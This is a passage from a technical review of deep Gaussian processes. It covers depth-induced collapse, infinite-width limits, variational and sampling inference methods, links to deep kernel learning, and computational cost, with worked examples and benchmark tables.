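In a real GP layer the variance also depends on h, so the first term is an average over the possible values of h. *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes* (Ustyuzhaninov, Bodin and colleagues, 2019) shows that this average can be smaller than the variance at the mean of h. Suppose the second layer has signal variance 1 and lengthscale 1, and its only data point is a noiseless value of 0 at h = 0. At h = 2 the output variance is 0.98. If h instead has mean 2 and variance 0.25, the output variance is 0.94, because h is sometimes closer to the data point. Ustyuzhaninov and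 colleagues point out that this decrease requires h to lie far from the points that summarise the data, which is rare in a model that fits well.

The calculation also assumes that the uncertainty in one layer is independent of the uncertainty in the next, which is usually false after training. Suppose each of two layers either leaves its input unchanged or flips its sign, and the data show that the two together leave it unchanged. Then either both layers flip the sign or neither does, so each layer is uncertain but the output isn't. Treating the layers as independent would make the output x or −x with equal probability. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues show that approximations with this independence avoid this bad fit by making every layer nearly deterministic, which removes the extra variance that a deep GP is meant to provide.

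### Slopes that vanish with depth

Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks*, found that a long chain of zero-mean GPs is a poor prior. When each layer has one input and one output, the slope of the whole function is the product of the layers' slopes, by the chain rule. For a squared-exponential kernel with signal variance s² and lengthscale ℓ, the layers' slopes are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance s²/ℓ².

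Let s = ℓ = 1, so that every slope is a standard normal variable. The mean square of the product is then 1 at any depth. But the logarithm of a standard normal's absolute value averages −0.635, so the geometric mean of the absolute slope shrinks by a factor of e^−0.635, or 0.53, with every layer. After ten layers it is about 0.002. The mean square stays at 1 only because of rare, very steep slopes: after ten layers, the absolute slope exceeds 1 in about 2% of draws. (The formula in Duvenaud and colleagues' paper gives −1.27 for these settings, which is the value for the squared slope.)

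A higher signal variance slows the decline. Duvenaud and colleagues set s²/ℓ² to π/2, which keeps the mean absolute slope at 1, but the geometric mean of the absolute slope is still multiplied by 0.66 at each layer and falls to 0.017 after ten. In one draw they plotted, the ten-layer function stayed between about 0.88 and 0.93 for inputs from −4 to 4. If a layer maps two inputs to the same value, their values also match in all later layers, because each later function receives the same input for both.

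With several outputs per layer, each layer's slopes form a random matrix. Stacking layers multiplies these matrices, and one direction soon dominates. For two inputs and two outputs per layer, the ratio between the largest and smallest stretching factors typically doubles with each layer, reaching roughly 1,000 after ten. The output then changes noticeably in only one direction of the input space, so it can't represent anything that depends on two separate properties of the input. The effect is much weaker with wide layers. In simulations by Duvenaud and colleagues, the stretching factors stayed fairly even for hundreds of layers when the width was above 100.

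### When a chain collapses

Dunlop, Girolami and colleagues (2017), in *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?*, give a condition under which the function becomes constant as layers are added. For layers of width m, they prove that each layer multiplies the expected squared distance between two points by at most ms²/ℓ². If this factor is below 1, all distances shrink to zero. If it is 0.5, the expected squared distance after ten layers is less than a thousandth of its starting value.

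*Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems* (Tong and Choi, 2020) derives a tighter bound. With m = s = ℓ = 1, Dunlop and colleagues' bound allows an expected squared distance of 1 to stay at 1, while Tong and Choi's falls to 0.59, 0.41 and 0.32 over the next three layers. The paper also reports that a spectral mixture kernel, which multiplies a squared exponential by a cosine, avoids the collapse.

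Both bounds concern averages, which a few large distances can dominate. *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?* (Kozdoba and Mannor, 2026) finds the exact threshold for the squared-exponential kernel by tracking the logarithm of the distance instead. In one dimension with signal variance 1, the chain collapses if the lengthscale is above 0.53, the same number as in the slope calculation. At a lengthscale of 0.7, the mean square slope doubles with every layer, but the typical slope is multiplied by 0.76, so almost every function still becomes flat. The threshold rises to about 3.0 in ten dimensions and 9.95 in 100.

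Kozdoba and Mannor prove that, below the threshold, the outputs approach a limiting distribution that is neither constant nor Gaussian. An infinitely deep chain is still not useful for regression, because this limit is the same for every set of distinct inputs. Two inputs 0.001 apart end up with the same joint distribution as two inputs 10 apart, so all information about which inputs were close is lost. They suggest using the limit as a prior for generating data, where this matters less. Interesting structure is also hard to find in high dimensions. With 100 dimensions, they saw it only at lengthscales within about 1% of the threshold, and at 90% of the threshold the points looked like independent Gaussian noise.

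Dunlop and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of deep GP in which each layer sets the local lengthscale of the next. As layers are added, the distribution converges to a fixed limit at a geometric rate, so after some depth further layers add very little. They suggest this is one reason most applications use only a few layers.

### Input connections and linear mean functions

Duvenaud and colleagues' remedy, which Radford Neal had proposed for neural networks in 1995, is to give every layer the original input as well:

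F_l(x) = f_l(F_{l−1}(x), x).

In one dimension with standard normal slopes, the new slope is a·s′ + b, where s′ is the slope of the layers below and a and b are independent standard normal variables. For a given s′, its variance is s′² + 1, which is at least 1, so the typical slope never falls below 0.53. Chains of 50 layers in five dimensions also kept several directions of similar strength.

Perlino, Hamelijnck and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, prove that such chains do not collapse. For two inputs one lengthscale apart, the direct connection ensures that the difference between their outputs at the next layer has variance at least 0.79, even if the previous layer has merged them. Their theorem then implies that, as the chain gets deeper, the outputs differ by more than 0.5 in at least 57% of layers in the long run. Measurements of a middle layer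 have a similar effect, because they show that two inputs have different values there. Such measurements exist when, for example, the middle layer represents the output of a simulator that takes less compute.

Salimbeni and Deisenroth instead give each inner layer a linear mean function, so that the layer adds a random correction to its input rather than replacing it. If the width stays the same, the mean is the input itself. Otherwise it is a projection onto the directions in which the data vary most. They took the idea partly from residual networks. *Thin and Deep Gaussian Processes* (2023) uses sampled covariance matrices to illustrate that all points become highly correlated in a deep zero-mean chain, and that a linear mean prevents this.

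How well a linear mean works depends on the size of the corrections that the Gaussian process adds to it. With the input itself as the mean, a layer's slope is 1 plus a Gaussian random variable. The table shows the geometric mean of the absolute slope after ten layers in one dimension.

| Chain | Typical slope after ten layers |
|---|---|
| Zero mean, random slopes with standard deviation 1 | 0.002 |
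| Identity mean, random part with standard deviation 1 | 0.12 |
| Identity mean, random part with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Input connected to every layer | at least 0.53 |

Small corrections lose almost nothing, but large ones can still flatten a deep chain. Tong and Choi argue that a non-zero mean function rules out the collapse as long as it takes different values at the two inputs. An identity mean takes different values only if the layer below has kept the inputs apart, so it protects less against collapse than a direct connection to the original input. The difference probably matters little for the two to five layers people commonly use.

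### What width removes

Wide layers preserve more directions, but Pleiss and Cunningham show that making every layer very wide removes the reason for having layers. They prove that a zero-mean deep GP becomes a single GP as the widths of its hidden layers go to infinity.

This happens because, for a layer of width H, the next kernel depends on the squared distance between two hidden vectors divided by H, which is an average of H independent terms. For a first hidden layer, the standard deviation of this average relative to its mean is √(2/H), or 141% for one unit, 26% for 30 and 4% for 1,000. In a narrow layer, two inputs may therefore be close together in one draw and far apart in another, and the data can favour one arrangement over the other. In a very wide layer, the distance is practically the same in every draw, so the arrangement cannot be learned from the data.

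For two squared-exponential layers with lengthscales scaled to their number of inputs, the limiting kernel is exp(k(x, x′) − 1), where k is the first layer's kernel. Duvenaud and colleagues had derived the same formula for a kernel built from fixed, composed features. An infinitely wide deep GP is therefore a GP on features that data can't change, so it can't fit the step in the earlier example. Widening also gives less protection against collapse under this scaling. A larger m makes Dunlop and colleagues' condition easier to escape if ℓ is fixed, but the condition stays the same if ℓ² grows in proportion to m, as it does here.

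Pleiss and Cunningham tested the effects of width and depth on six regression data sets with at most 1,000 points. They sampled from the posterior directly, so errors from the usual approximations could not distort the comparison, and they gave the models in each comparison the same prior mean and covariance. Two-layer models did best with a width of 1 or 2 and got steadily worse as width increased. For depth, the test log likelihoods were as follows:

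| Data set | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | −0.532 | −0.520 | −0.482 |
| Boston | −0.890 | −0.684 | −0.609 |
| Energy | −0.477 | −0.434 | −0.383 |
| Concrete | −0.663 | −0.573 | −0.620 |
| Power | −0.249 | −0.260 | −0.251 |
| PolTele | −0.476 | −0.381 | −0.318 |

Three layers beat one on every data set except Power, where the difference was negligible. The kernel settings were those that worked best for the single GP, which if anything disadvantaged the deeper models. However, the data sets were small and the deepest model had only three layers, so the results don't show how long chains perform. Pleiss and Cunningham also caution that extra width may make a model easier to train with approximate methods, which their experiments did not use.

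### Collapse in the prior and in a trained network

A deep GP with zero-mean layers and a trained feature extractor can both map different inputs to the same point. In the deep GP this happens at random, before any data arrive, while in the network it happens during training, usually along directions that it did not need to preserve to fit the labels.

The example with a single measurement, y = 1 at x = 0, shows how this affects the error bars. The noise variance is 0.1, and every layer has signal variance 1 and lengthscale 1. The table gives the prediction at x = 3.

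| Model | Mean at x = 3 | Variance at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single GP on x | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| GP on a network feature that merges 0 and 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Two-layer deep GP, zero mean | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Three-layer deep GP, zero mean | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Zero-mean deep GP as depth goes to infinity | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The two-layer model has a much wider error bar than the GP on the collapsed feature, because some draws of its first layer keep the inputs apart. As layers are added, a growing share of draws merge the inputs, and in the limit of infinite depth the deep GP is exactly as overconfident as the collapsed network. Randomness in every layer therefore helps only if the prior gives enough weight to functions that keep inputs apart. The input connections and linear means are meant to provide that weight.

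A shallow deep GP can also recover more easily when new data contradict a merger. Suppose a second measurement, at x = 3, gives −1. The pair of measurements is about 3,700 times as probable under a first layer that maps the two inputs far apart as under one that merges them, so the posterior shifts almost entirely to first layers that separate them. A GP on a frozen feature has only one feature map, so it would have to treat the disagreement as noise until someone retrained the network.

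## Fitting a deep Gaussian process to data

The deep GP predictions at the end of the last section average over every possible first layer. A computer can compute this average by brute force for one or two measurements. With N measurements and D hidden outputs, the average runs over N × D hidden values, and every practical method approximates it.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Let H be the matrix of hidden values of a two-layer model at the training inputs. The marginal likelihood is

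p(y) = ∫ p(y | H) p(H) dH.

For a fixed H, p(y | H) is a Gaussian density with covariance K(H) + σ²I. The density depends on H through the inverse and determinant of this matrix, so the integral over H has no closed form. Numerical integration on a grid is also impractical, because 1,000 data points and nine hidden outputs already give 9,000 dimensions.

The posterior is also hard to approximate with a Gaussian because it can have more than one peak. The example in the last section had two measurements, 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 3. With the same settings, let d be the difference between the hidden values at these two inputs. Before the measurements, the most likely value of d is 0. Afterwards, its density has two equal peaks, near −1.45 and 1.45, and is about 1,500 times lower at 0. A Gaussian has only one peak, so it must either cover one of these and miss the other, or centre on 0, which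 is now a very unlikely value.

Ignoring one peak does no harm in this example, because the two are mirror images and give the same predictions. It matters when the peaks represent explanations of the data that lead to different predictions for new inputs.

### The first variational method

Damianou and Lawrence's 2012 bound relied on a strong simplification that gave every hidden value its own independent Gaussian, regardless of what the layer below produced for that input. Salimbeni and Deisenroth point out that the output is then the same as that of a single GP with noisy inputs, so the approximation can't express what makes the model deep. It also needs two numbers for every hidden value, or 18 billion for a billion data points and nine hidden outputs.

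Assuming independence makes the error bars too narrow. If two quantities each have posterior variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the independent Gaussian approximation with the lowest KL divergence to the posterior gives each a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A wider approximation would put more probability on combinations that are very unlikely under the true posterior, which the divergence penalises heavily. The layers of a deep GP are often strongly correlated because a change in one layer requires a matching change in the next.

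When Salimbeni and Deisenroth optimised this bound, the signal-to-noise ratio of some layers went to zero, so those layers passed on almost nothing but noise. A likely reason is that carrying a signal increases the KL divergence penalty but does little to improve the fit when a layer's inputs do not depend on the layer below. Researchers are still studying a related failure in newer variational deep GPs called posterior collapse, in which the fitted distribution falls back to the prior, as in *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* (2026).

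### Doubly stochastic variational inference

Salimbeni and Deisenroth gave up on a bound with a formula and estimated it from random draws instead. Their method, doubly stochastic variational inference (DSVI), works as follows:

1. Give each layer l its own M inducing points, and a Gaussian q(u_l) with mean m_l and covariance S_l over the function values there. The Gaussians of different layers are independent.
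2. Pick a random batch of B training examples.
3. Send each input x through the layers, starting from h₀ = x. At each layer, draw h_l = μ_l(h_{l−1}) + ε √v_l(h_{l−1}), where μ_l and v_l are the mean and variance from the inducing-point formulas and ε is a fresh standard normal number.
4. Use the draws to estimate the bound, scaling the sum over the batch by N/B:

 ELBO = Σᵢ E[log p(yᵢ | h_L for input i)] − Σ_l KL(q(u_l) ‖ p(u_l)).

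5. Take a gradient step on all the m_l and S_l, the inducing locations, the kernel settings and the noise variance.

The name refers to two sources of randomness, the batches and the draws of hidden values, neither of which biases the estimate. Step 3 takes little computation because, given the inducing-point distributions, the output for one example depends only on that example's own path through the layers, so the algorithm never has to compute the covariance between different training examples. Writing each draw as a mean plus scaled noise also lets the algorithm backpropagate gradients through it, as in a neural network.

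To predict at a new input, the user sends it through the inner layers T times and averages the T Gaussians from the last layer. In the earlier example, the hidden value h has mean 0.5 and variance 0.04, and the last layer has mean 2h and variance 0.1. Three draws of ε, 1, −0.5 and −1.5, give hidden values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The prediction is an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4, each with variance 0.1. This mixture has mean 0.87 and variance 0.27, while the exact values are 1.00 and 0.26. With more draws, the mixture can be skewed or have several peaks, unlike a single GP's prediction.

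Salimbeni and Deisenroth say their method does not force independence between layers. This is true of the hidden values, since each layer's draw depends on the previous layer's. But the layers' functions are still independent, because q(u₁) and q(u₂) are. If the first layer's function changes sign in one draw, the second layer's function does not adjust to match.

### Accuracy, from hundreds of points to a billion

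Salimbeni and Deisenroth used the same settings and starting values for every data set. The table shows their results on large data sets. The first three columns give the root-mean-square error, where lower is better, and the last gives the AUROC (AUC) for distinguishing simulated Higgs boson events from background events.

| Model | Song release year, 463,810 points | Flight delay, 700,000 | Taxi journey time in seconds, 1 billion | HIGGS, 11 million |
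|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GP, 500 inducing points | 9.89 | 25.1 | 330.7 | 0.794 |
| Two layers | 9.58 | 24.6 | 281.4 | 0.830 |
| Three layers | 8.98 | 24.3 | 270.4 | 0.837 |
| Four layers | 8.93 | 24.2 | 268.0 | 0.841 |
| Five layers | 8.87 | 24.1 | 266.4 | 0.846 |

The deep models had only 100 inducing points per layer. On the taxi data, the five-layer model's error was 21% lower than that of a single GP with 100 inducing points and 19% lower than that of one with 500. Most of this improvement came from adding the second layer, and going from three layers to five reduced the error by only 1.5%. Even 500 inducing points summarize a billion data points very coarsely, so some of the advantage may come from using few inducing points better rather than from depth itself, though the distinction hardly matters to a user with a fixed budget.

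On HIGGS, a five-layer neural network reached 0.885, so the deep GP closed a little over half the gap between the single GP and the network. On SUSY, a similar physics data set, the deep GP scored 0.877 and a deep network 0.876.

They also tested eight smaller regression data sets. The deepest model had the best log likelihood on five, and the deep GP did about as well as a single GP on the other three. One of those three was Boston, the small data set on which deep kernel learning overfitted badly in Ober and colleagues' tests. Every deep model beat a single GP with five times as many inducing points on three of the eight data sets. Expectation propagation, an earlier inference method for deep GPs, often did worse than a single GP, though its starting values may not have suited the wide layers in this comparison.

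The gains on raw images were small. For handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 97.5% with one layer to 98.1% with three, but other researchers had already reached 98.4% with a single GP and 1,000 inducing points. The inner layers had at most 30 outputs, and their linear mean was a fixed projection of the 784 pixels. Salimbeni and Deisenroth name high-dimensional inner layers as the main limitation of their approach.

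### Sampling from the posterior

DSVI still assumes that the inducing values have a Gaussian posterior. Havasi, Hernández-Lobato and Murillo-Fuentes (2018) tested this assumption in *Inference in Deep Gaussian Processes using Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. For each regression data set, they drew samples of 100 randomly chosen inducing values and checked whether the tails were as heavy as a Gaussian's. Every data set had values that failed the test at a very strict threshold. The posterior is therefore not Gaussian, but the test doesn't measure how much this affects predictions. Either heavy tails or multiple peaks can cause a failure, so failing the test doesn't by itself show that there are multiple peaks, though some of their histograms do show several. In a two-layer toy problem with two equally good solutions, DSVI settled on one of them depending on its starting values,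 while sampling found both.

Their sampler treats the inducing values u as the position of a particle that rolls across a landscape whose height is U(u) = −log p(u | y). With unit mass, momentum r, step size ε and friction C, each step is

Δu = εr

Δr = −ε∇U(u) − εCr + random noise.

The gradient pulls the particle towards probable values, and the noise balances the friction so that the particle keeps moving. The sampler needs gradients only from small batches of data. Havasi and colleagues keep one position in every 50 until they have 200, then average the predictions from those positions.

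The kernel settings need separate treatment. If the program adjusts them to the current position at every step, they overfit to a position that keeps changing. Havasi and colleagues instead keep a window of recent positions, replace the oldest with a new one at each step, and adjust the settings to one chosen at random. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) also samples the kernel settings and the inducing locations.

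Even a sampler that ran forever would not reach the exact posterior, because its gradient comes from random draws of the hidden values and is, on average, the gradient of a lower bound on log p(u, y) rather than of log p(u, y) itself. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also wanted to use the method as a reference for their own work but found the existing implementation very unstable.

### Implicit posteriors and diffusion

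Another option is to train a neural network that turns random noise into inducing values. Such a network can produce distributions of almost any shape, but it gives no formula for their density, which the KL term requires. *Implicit Posterior Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) estimates the KL term through a two-player game inspired by generative adversarial networks. One player is trained to distinguish generated inducing values from draws from the prior, which provides the estimate. The other uses that estimate to improve the generator. At an equilibrium of the game, the generator produces samples from the true posterior, but training may not reach an equilibrium.

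Diffusion methods replace the single step from noise to inducing values with many small random steps, each guided by a network. The ELBO then includes a penalty for how far the guided path departs from a reference process, so training doesn't need an adversarial network. The first version, from 2024, always started from the same Gaussian around zero, which could be far from the posterior. *Diffusion Bridge Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shortens the path by training a second network to predict a starting mean for each layer's inducing values from their locations. The network uses the inducing locations in place of the training data, which would be too large to process at every step.

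Xu and colleagues compared five methods, each using 128 inducing points per layer. The image columns are for four-layer models and the HIGGS column is for five-layer models.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing photographs | CIFAR-10 | HIGGS, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSVI | 97.41% | 87.99% | 91.79% | 0.846 |
| Hamiltonian sampling | 97.55% | 87.08% | 92.94% | 0.853 |
| Implicit posterior | 97.80% | 88.90% | 93.52% | 0.852 |
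| Diffusion, fixed start | 99.01% | 90.85% | 95.56% | 0.857 |
| Diffusion bridge | 99.10% | 91.07% | 95.68% | 0.859 |

Diffusion beats the older methods in every column, and the learned start adds 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on images. The size of the lead over DSVI is less certain. With three layers, DSVI reached 97.17% on the digits here but 98.11% in Salimbeni and Deisenroth's tests, which used fewer inducing points. The diffusion bridge scored 99.02% with three layers, so using the older DSVI figure would halve the lead. On HIGGS, replacing the Gaussian posterior with the best alternative added 0.013, slightly less than going from two layers to five did. The result is still well below the neural network's 0.885.

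On CIFAR-10, the hardest image task in the table, the deep GP's inputs were features from ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, rather than pixels. The result is therefore little evidence of whether deep GPs can learn image features themselves. The comparison also omits the accuracy of ResNet-20 alone and of a single GP on the same features, so we can't tell what the stacked GP layers contributed to the 95.68%. A plain Wide ResNet, a larger network, had reached 96.2% in the tests of DUE.

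### Deep sigma point processes

All the methods so far try to approximate the posterior more closely. Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner (2020), in *Deep Sigma Point Processes*, argue that users mostly care about the predictive distribution and that training should target it directly. To see the difference, take a single GP with inducing points and Gaussian noise. If its prediction at a training input has mean μ and function variance v, the ELBO's term for that input is

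log N(y | μ, σ²) − v/(2σ²),

where N(y | μ, σ²) is a Gaussian density. The function variance v appears only as a penalty. The alternative is the log density that the model would actually give to y as a prediction,

log N(y | μ, σ² + v).

Suppose the noise variance is 0.1 and the prediction misses y by 1. Raising v from 0 to 0.9 lowers the ELBO's term from −4.77 to −9.27 but raises the predictive term from −4.77 to −1.42. Under the ELBO, the main way to account for large errors is to increase σ², which widens the error bars everywhere. Under the predictive objective, the model can instead increase v just where the errors are large.

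In a deep GP the prediction is an average over random hidden values, and the log of an average of a few draws is a biased estimate of the log of the true average. Jankowiak and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the randomness. They replace the draws with a small number of fixed positions, usually ten, at

hidden value = mean + ξₛ × standard deviation,

and give position s the weight ωₛ. Training learns both the ξₛ and the ωₛ. The prediction is then a weighted mixture of ten Gaussians with an exact formula, and the training objective is its log density minus a multiple of the usual KL terms.

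They tested this on 12 regression data sets with roughly 10,000 to a million points. The two-layer model's log likelihood averaged about 0.75 nats per data point higher than that of a two-layer variational deep GP, so it gave the observed values about twice the probability density. On five robotics data sets with several outputs, the difference was 0.82 nats. The variational deep GP predicted the values themselves about as well, so most of the difference was in the error bars. A third layer added little to either model.

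A single GP trained on the predictive objective also ranked better on log likelihood than the two-layer variational deep GP, with an average rank of 2.33 against 3.55 among five methods. For error bars on these data, the choice of objective mattered more than the second layer. The comparison seems fair, since Jankowiak and colleagues also tuned the weight of the KL terms for the deep GP.

Under the new objective, the function variance can absorb noise that varies across regions, so it is no longer purely epistemic. This helps prediction, but it may mislead someone choosing where to collect more data, because a region can have a high function variance that no amount of data would remove.

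### Working with the hidden values directly

Researchers who emulate slow computer simulations often work directly with the hidden values at the training inputs instead of using inducing points. Sauer and colleagues (2023) sample these values and the kernel settings from their joint posterior. *Efficient Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates via Mini-Batch Latent MAP Estimation* (Chang and Sung, 2026) describes a later version that uses the Vecchia approximation to handle more data. Like the conditional marginal likelihood, this approximation writes p(y) as a product of predictions made one point at a time, but it conditions each value on only a few of the earlier ones, usually its nearest neighbours. Each factor then involves only a small matrix. This sampling approach accounts for more of the uncertainty than any other method here, but it is by far the slowest of those that Chang and Sung compared.

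Chang and Sung's own method, from October 2026, looks for the single most probable set of hidden values. It maximises

log p(H) + log p(y | H)

over H and the kernel settings together. The first term keeps the hidden values smooth as a function of the input, and the second makes them useful for predicting y. In the example with two measurements, the method would return one of the two peaks and ignore the spread around it. At a new input, however, the hidden value still has a variance, and with a squared-exponential kernel there are exact formulas for the mean and variance of the resulting prediction.

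Batches are harder to use here than in DSVI. The objective doesn't split into a sum over data points, so a batch leaves out the correlations with points outside it and gives a biased gradient. Chang and Sung let the batch size grow with the square root of the number of passes through the data, from 150 to at most 500, which reduces the bias as training proceeds. They also hold back 10% or 20% of the data and keep the version with the lowest error on it, a sensible precaution with so many free hidden values.

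Chang and Sung compared their method with DSVI, Hamiltonian sampling and Vecchia-based sampling on synthetic functions and simulation data. No method was best on every problem. Vecchia-based sampling did exceptionally well on the Schaffer function, which varies rapidly over short distances. Hamiltonian sampling did poorly on that function but was among the best on several smoother ones. The new method was near the best on most functions, with the clear exception of Turb. Two software packages for DSVI gave noticeably different results, so results from one implementation are not enough to judge a method. To save time, they ran shorter chains for Vecchia-based sampling than its software does by default, which may have reduced its accuracy.

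The largest real test used simulations of the drag on the GRACE satellites, with 10,000 training runs for each of three gases. The new method had the lowest median percentage error for all three. It and Hamiltonian sampling also had the best continuous ranked probability score, which rates the whole predictive distribution. But for data sets of this size, Chang and Sung use a faster predictor that feeds only the mean hidden value into the second layer, so the new method's predictions didn't account for uncertainty about the hidden values. Including that uncertainty seems to add little when simulations cover the input space densely.

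### How a deep GP turns into a deep kernel

A GP layer whose output is certain is a fixed function. If this happens to all the inner layers, the model is a single GP on fixed features, as in deep kernel learning. Chang and Sung do this deliberately in their faster predictor. In DSVI it can happen during training without the user noticing.

The cause is that the functions in different layers are independent. As the last section explained, independent layers can fit data with little noise only if each one is nearly deterministic. To measure this, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues fitted two-layer models to noiseless data with inputs between −1 and 1. Under DSVI, the first layer's standard deviation at x = 0 was 0.0014, so the layer was effectively deterministic.

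They then tried two approximations that let the layers vary together. The simpler one, a joint Gaussian over the inducing values of all layers, raised the standard deviation to 0.0065. The other uses each layer's values at the inducing points as the inducing locations of the next layer. If a draw flips the sign of the first layer's values, the second layer's inducing locations flip too, and the combination still fits the data. This approximation gave a standard deviation of 0.047, over 30 times that of DSVI, and raised the average ELBO from 13.4 to 36.3. The higher bound is good evidence that DSVI's near-certainty came from its own approximation and not from the data.

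Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues modelled a recording of heartbeats, using the first layer to stretch and compress time and the second for the shape of the beat. DSVI, which assumes the layers are independent, found practically one way of warping time, while linking the layers produced a wide range of warps that fitted equally well. Anyone interpreting the layers or aligning several recordings needs to know about this range, but they acknowledge that it may not matter for prediction alone, because all of these warps reproduce the same data.

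Dutordoir, Hensman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks as Point Estimates for Deep Gaussian Processes*, make the connection with networks exact. The mean of a GP layer with M inducing points is a weighted sum,

b₁k(z₁, x) + … + b_M k(z_M, x).

A network layer with M hidden units also computes a weighted sum, v₁σ(w₁ᵀx) + … + v_Mσ(w_Mᵀx), where σ now stands for the activation function. So passing only the means through a deep GP is the same as running a network whose activation function is the kernel. With a squared-exponential kernel, that activation is a bump around each inducing point, and such bumps are known to work poorly in networks. Dutordoir and colleagues suggest this is one reason deep GPs are hard to train.

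Their solution makes each inducing variable measure how strongly the function resembles a chosen shape, rather than the function's value at a point. The variable's covariance with f(x) is that shape evaluated at x, so if the shape is a standard activation function, the layer's mean is an ordinary network layer. The shape has to suit the kernel. The popular ReLU activation, which is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones, has a kink that makes these inducing variables ill-defined for their kernel, but a smoothed version called softplus works.

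This lets the user train a deep GP in two stages. The user first trains a network in the normal way, then copies its weights into the means of the GP layers and sets the variances to 0.00001. Training then continues on the ELBO, adjusting both the means and the variances. On five of seven regression data sets, the resulting three-layer deep GP had a better log likelihood than the original network, and across the seven it consistently beat a deep GP with ordinary inducing points.

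Two differences from deep kernel learning remain even when the inner layers are nearly certain. The first is that this certainty holds only near the training data. Far from its inducing points, a GP layer returns to its prior variance, and the uncertainty about the hidden value passes into the prediction. The network in deep kernel learning outputs a single feature vector with no uncertainty for every input, however unusual.

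Second, a deep GP's ELBO penalizes the features it learns by subtracting a KL term for every layer. Moving an inducing value three prior standard deviations away from its prior mean adds 4.5 nats to that term. Near-certainty is also penalized. For an inducing value with prior variance 1, shrinking the standard deviation to 0.0014 adds about 6 nats, compared with 2.6 nats for 0.047. Deep kernel learning does not penalize changes to the network's weights, so it can rearrange a small data set to match its targets. This difference may be why the deep GP fell back to a single GP on Boston instead of overfitting as deep kernel learning did.

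## What each model costs to train and run

Most of a GP's computing time goes into working with a matrix of kernel values, and a deep GP repeats that work for every output of every layer. DKL needs only one layer of GPs, but it also runs a neural network. On tabular data, the network and the extra GP layers can take about the same amount of computing time. On images, the network usually takes far more than a small GP on top of it.

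### Counting operations

Exact GP inference on N training points takes on the order of N³ operations and N² memory. With 50,000 points, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries and fills 20 GB in double precision. Training repeats the roughly 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations every time it changes the kernel settings. Each repetition would take about 13 seconds on hardware that performs 10¹³ operations a second, so an exact GP of this size is just about feasible. With 100,000 points, the matrix would fill 80 GB and each repetition would take eight times as long.

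Some solvers never store the matrix. *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution step by step. Its time grows with N² and its memory with N. It was the fastest method for fitting and for mean predictions, but on the largest training sets it was slower than a GP with inducing points at computing full predictive covariances.

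With M inducing points, a pass over the data takes NM² operations. For N = 50,000 and M = 100, that is 5 × 10⁸ operations, 250,000 times fewer than N³. The saving depends on M staying small. If M is always 10% of N, the pass takes 0.01 × N³ operations, which is still cubic. Each training step also inverts an M × M matrix, so a step on a batch of B examples takes BM² + M³ operations. The M³ term matters when batches are small. With 1,000 inducing points and a batch size of 100, the inversion accounts for over 90% of the total.

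Salimbeni and Deisenroth give the computational complexity of evaluating a deep GP's ELBO as NM²(D₁ + … + D_L), where D_l is the number of outputs of layer l. A deep GP whose layers have 10, 10 and 1 outputs therefore needs 21 times as much computation as a single GP with one output.

Deep kernel learning (DKL) also has to run each data point through the network. For a data set on bicycle rentals, Stephenson used a network with 13 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 64 output features. Running one data point through this network takes 13 × 512 + 512 × 512 + 512 × 64 multiplications, or about 300,000. The table compares the models for N = 50,000 and M = 100.

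| Model | Operations per pass over the data | Operations per prediction, with variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| GP with inducing points, one output | 5 × 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| The same GP on the small network's features | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Deep GP with 10, 10 and 1 outputs | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁵ per random draw |

So even a small network takes about 30 times as much computation as the GP on top of it, and slightly more than the two extra GP layers. These counts leave out constant factors, including the gradient computation, which makes every model's training step take a few times more computation. They also leave out computing the kernel values. For D features, computing these between one input and M inducing points takes about MD operations, which is more than M² when D is larger than M.

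### Measured times for deep kernel learning

van Amersfoort and colleagues timed DUE, their distance-preserving DKL model, on CIFAR-10 with a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. An epoch, meaning one pass over the training data, took 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 1 minute 43 seconds for the same Wide ResNet with an ordinary output layer. Over the 200 epochs they used, that is 5.9 hours instead of 5.7. The GP added so little because it had only ten inducing points and the network was large. SVDKL, the earlier DKL method, took about twice as long as the plain network, which they attribute to its larger covariance matrix.

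Stephenson's model trains much faster on tabular data than a GP with inducing points. It took between 7 and 32 seconds on eight regression data sets, compared with 29 to 962 seconds for the other GP. This is partly because it uses a linear kernel on 64 features, so it only has to invert a 64 × 64 matrix. Stephenson also trained the network on at most four subsets of up to 20,000 points each, and gave the other GP twice as many training steps. The times were much closer on the largest data set, which has 2 million points. Stephenson's model took 16 seconds there, and the other GP took 29 seconds with only 100 inducing points.

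### Measured times for deep GPs

Salimbeni and Deisenroth timed single training steps on a Tesla K80 graphics card, with batches of 10,000 and one output per layer. A GP with 100 inducing points took 0.018 seconds per step, a two-layer deep GP took 0.030 and a five-layer one took 0.069. Five layers took 3.8 times as long as one, slightly less than the formula predicts. A single GP with 500 inducing points took 0.11 seconds, so adding four layers added less time than adding 400 inducing points.

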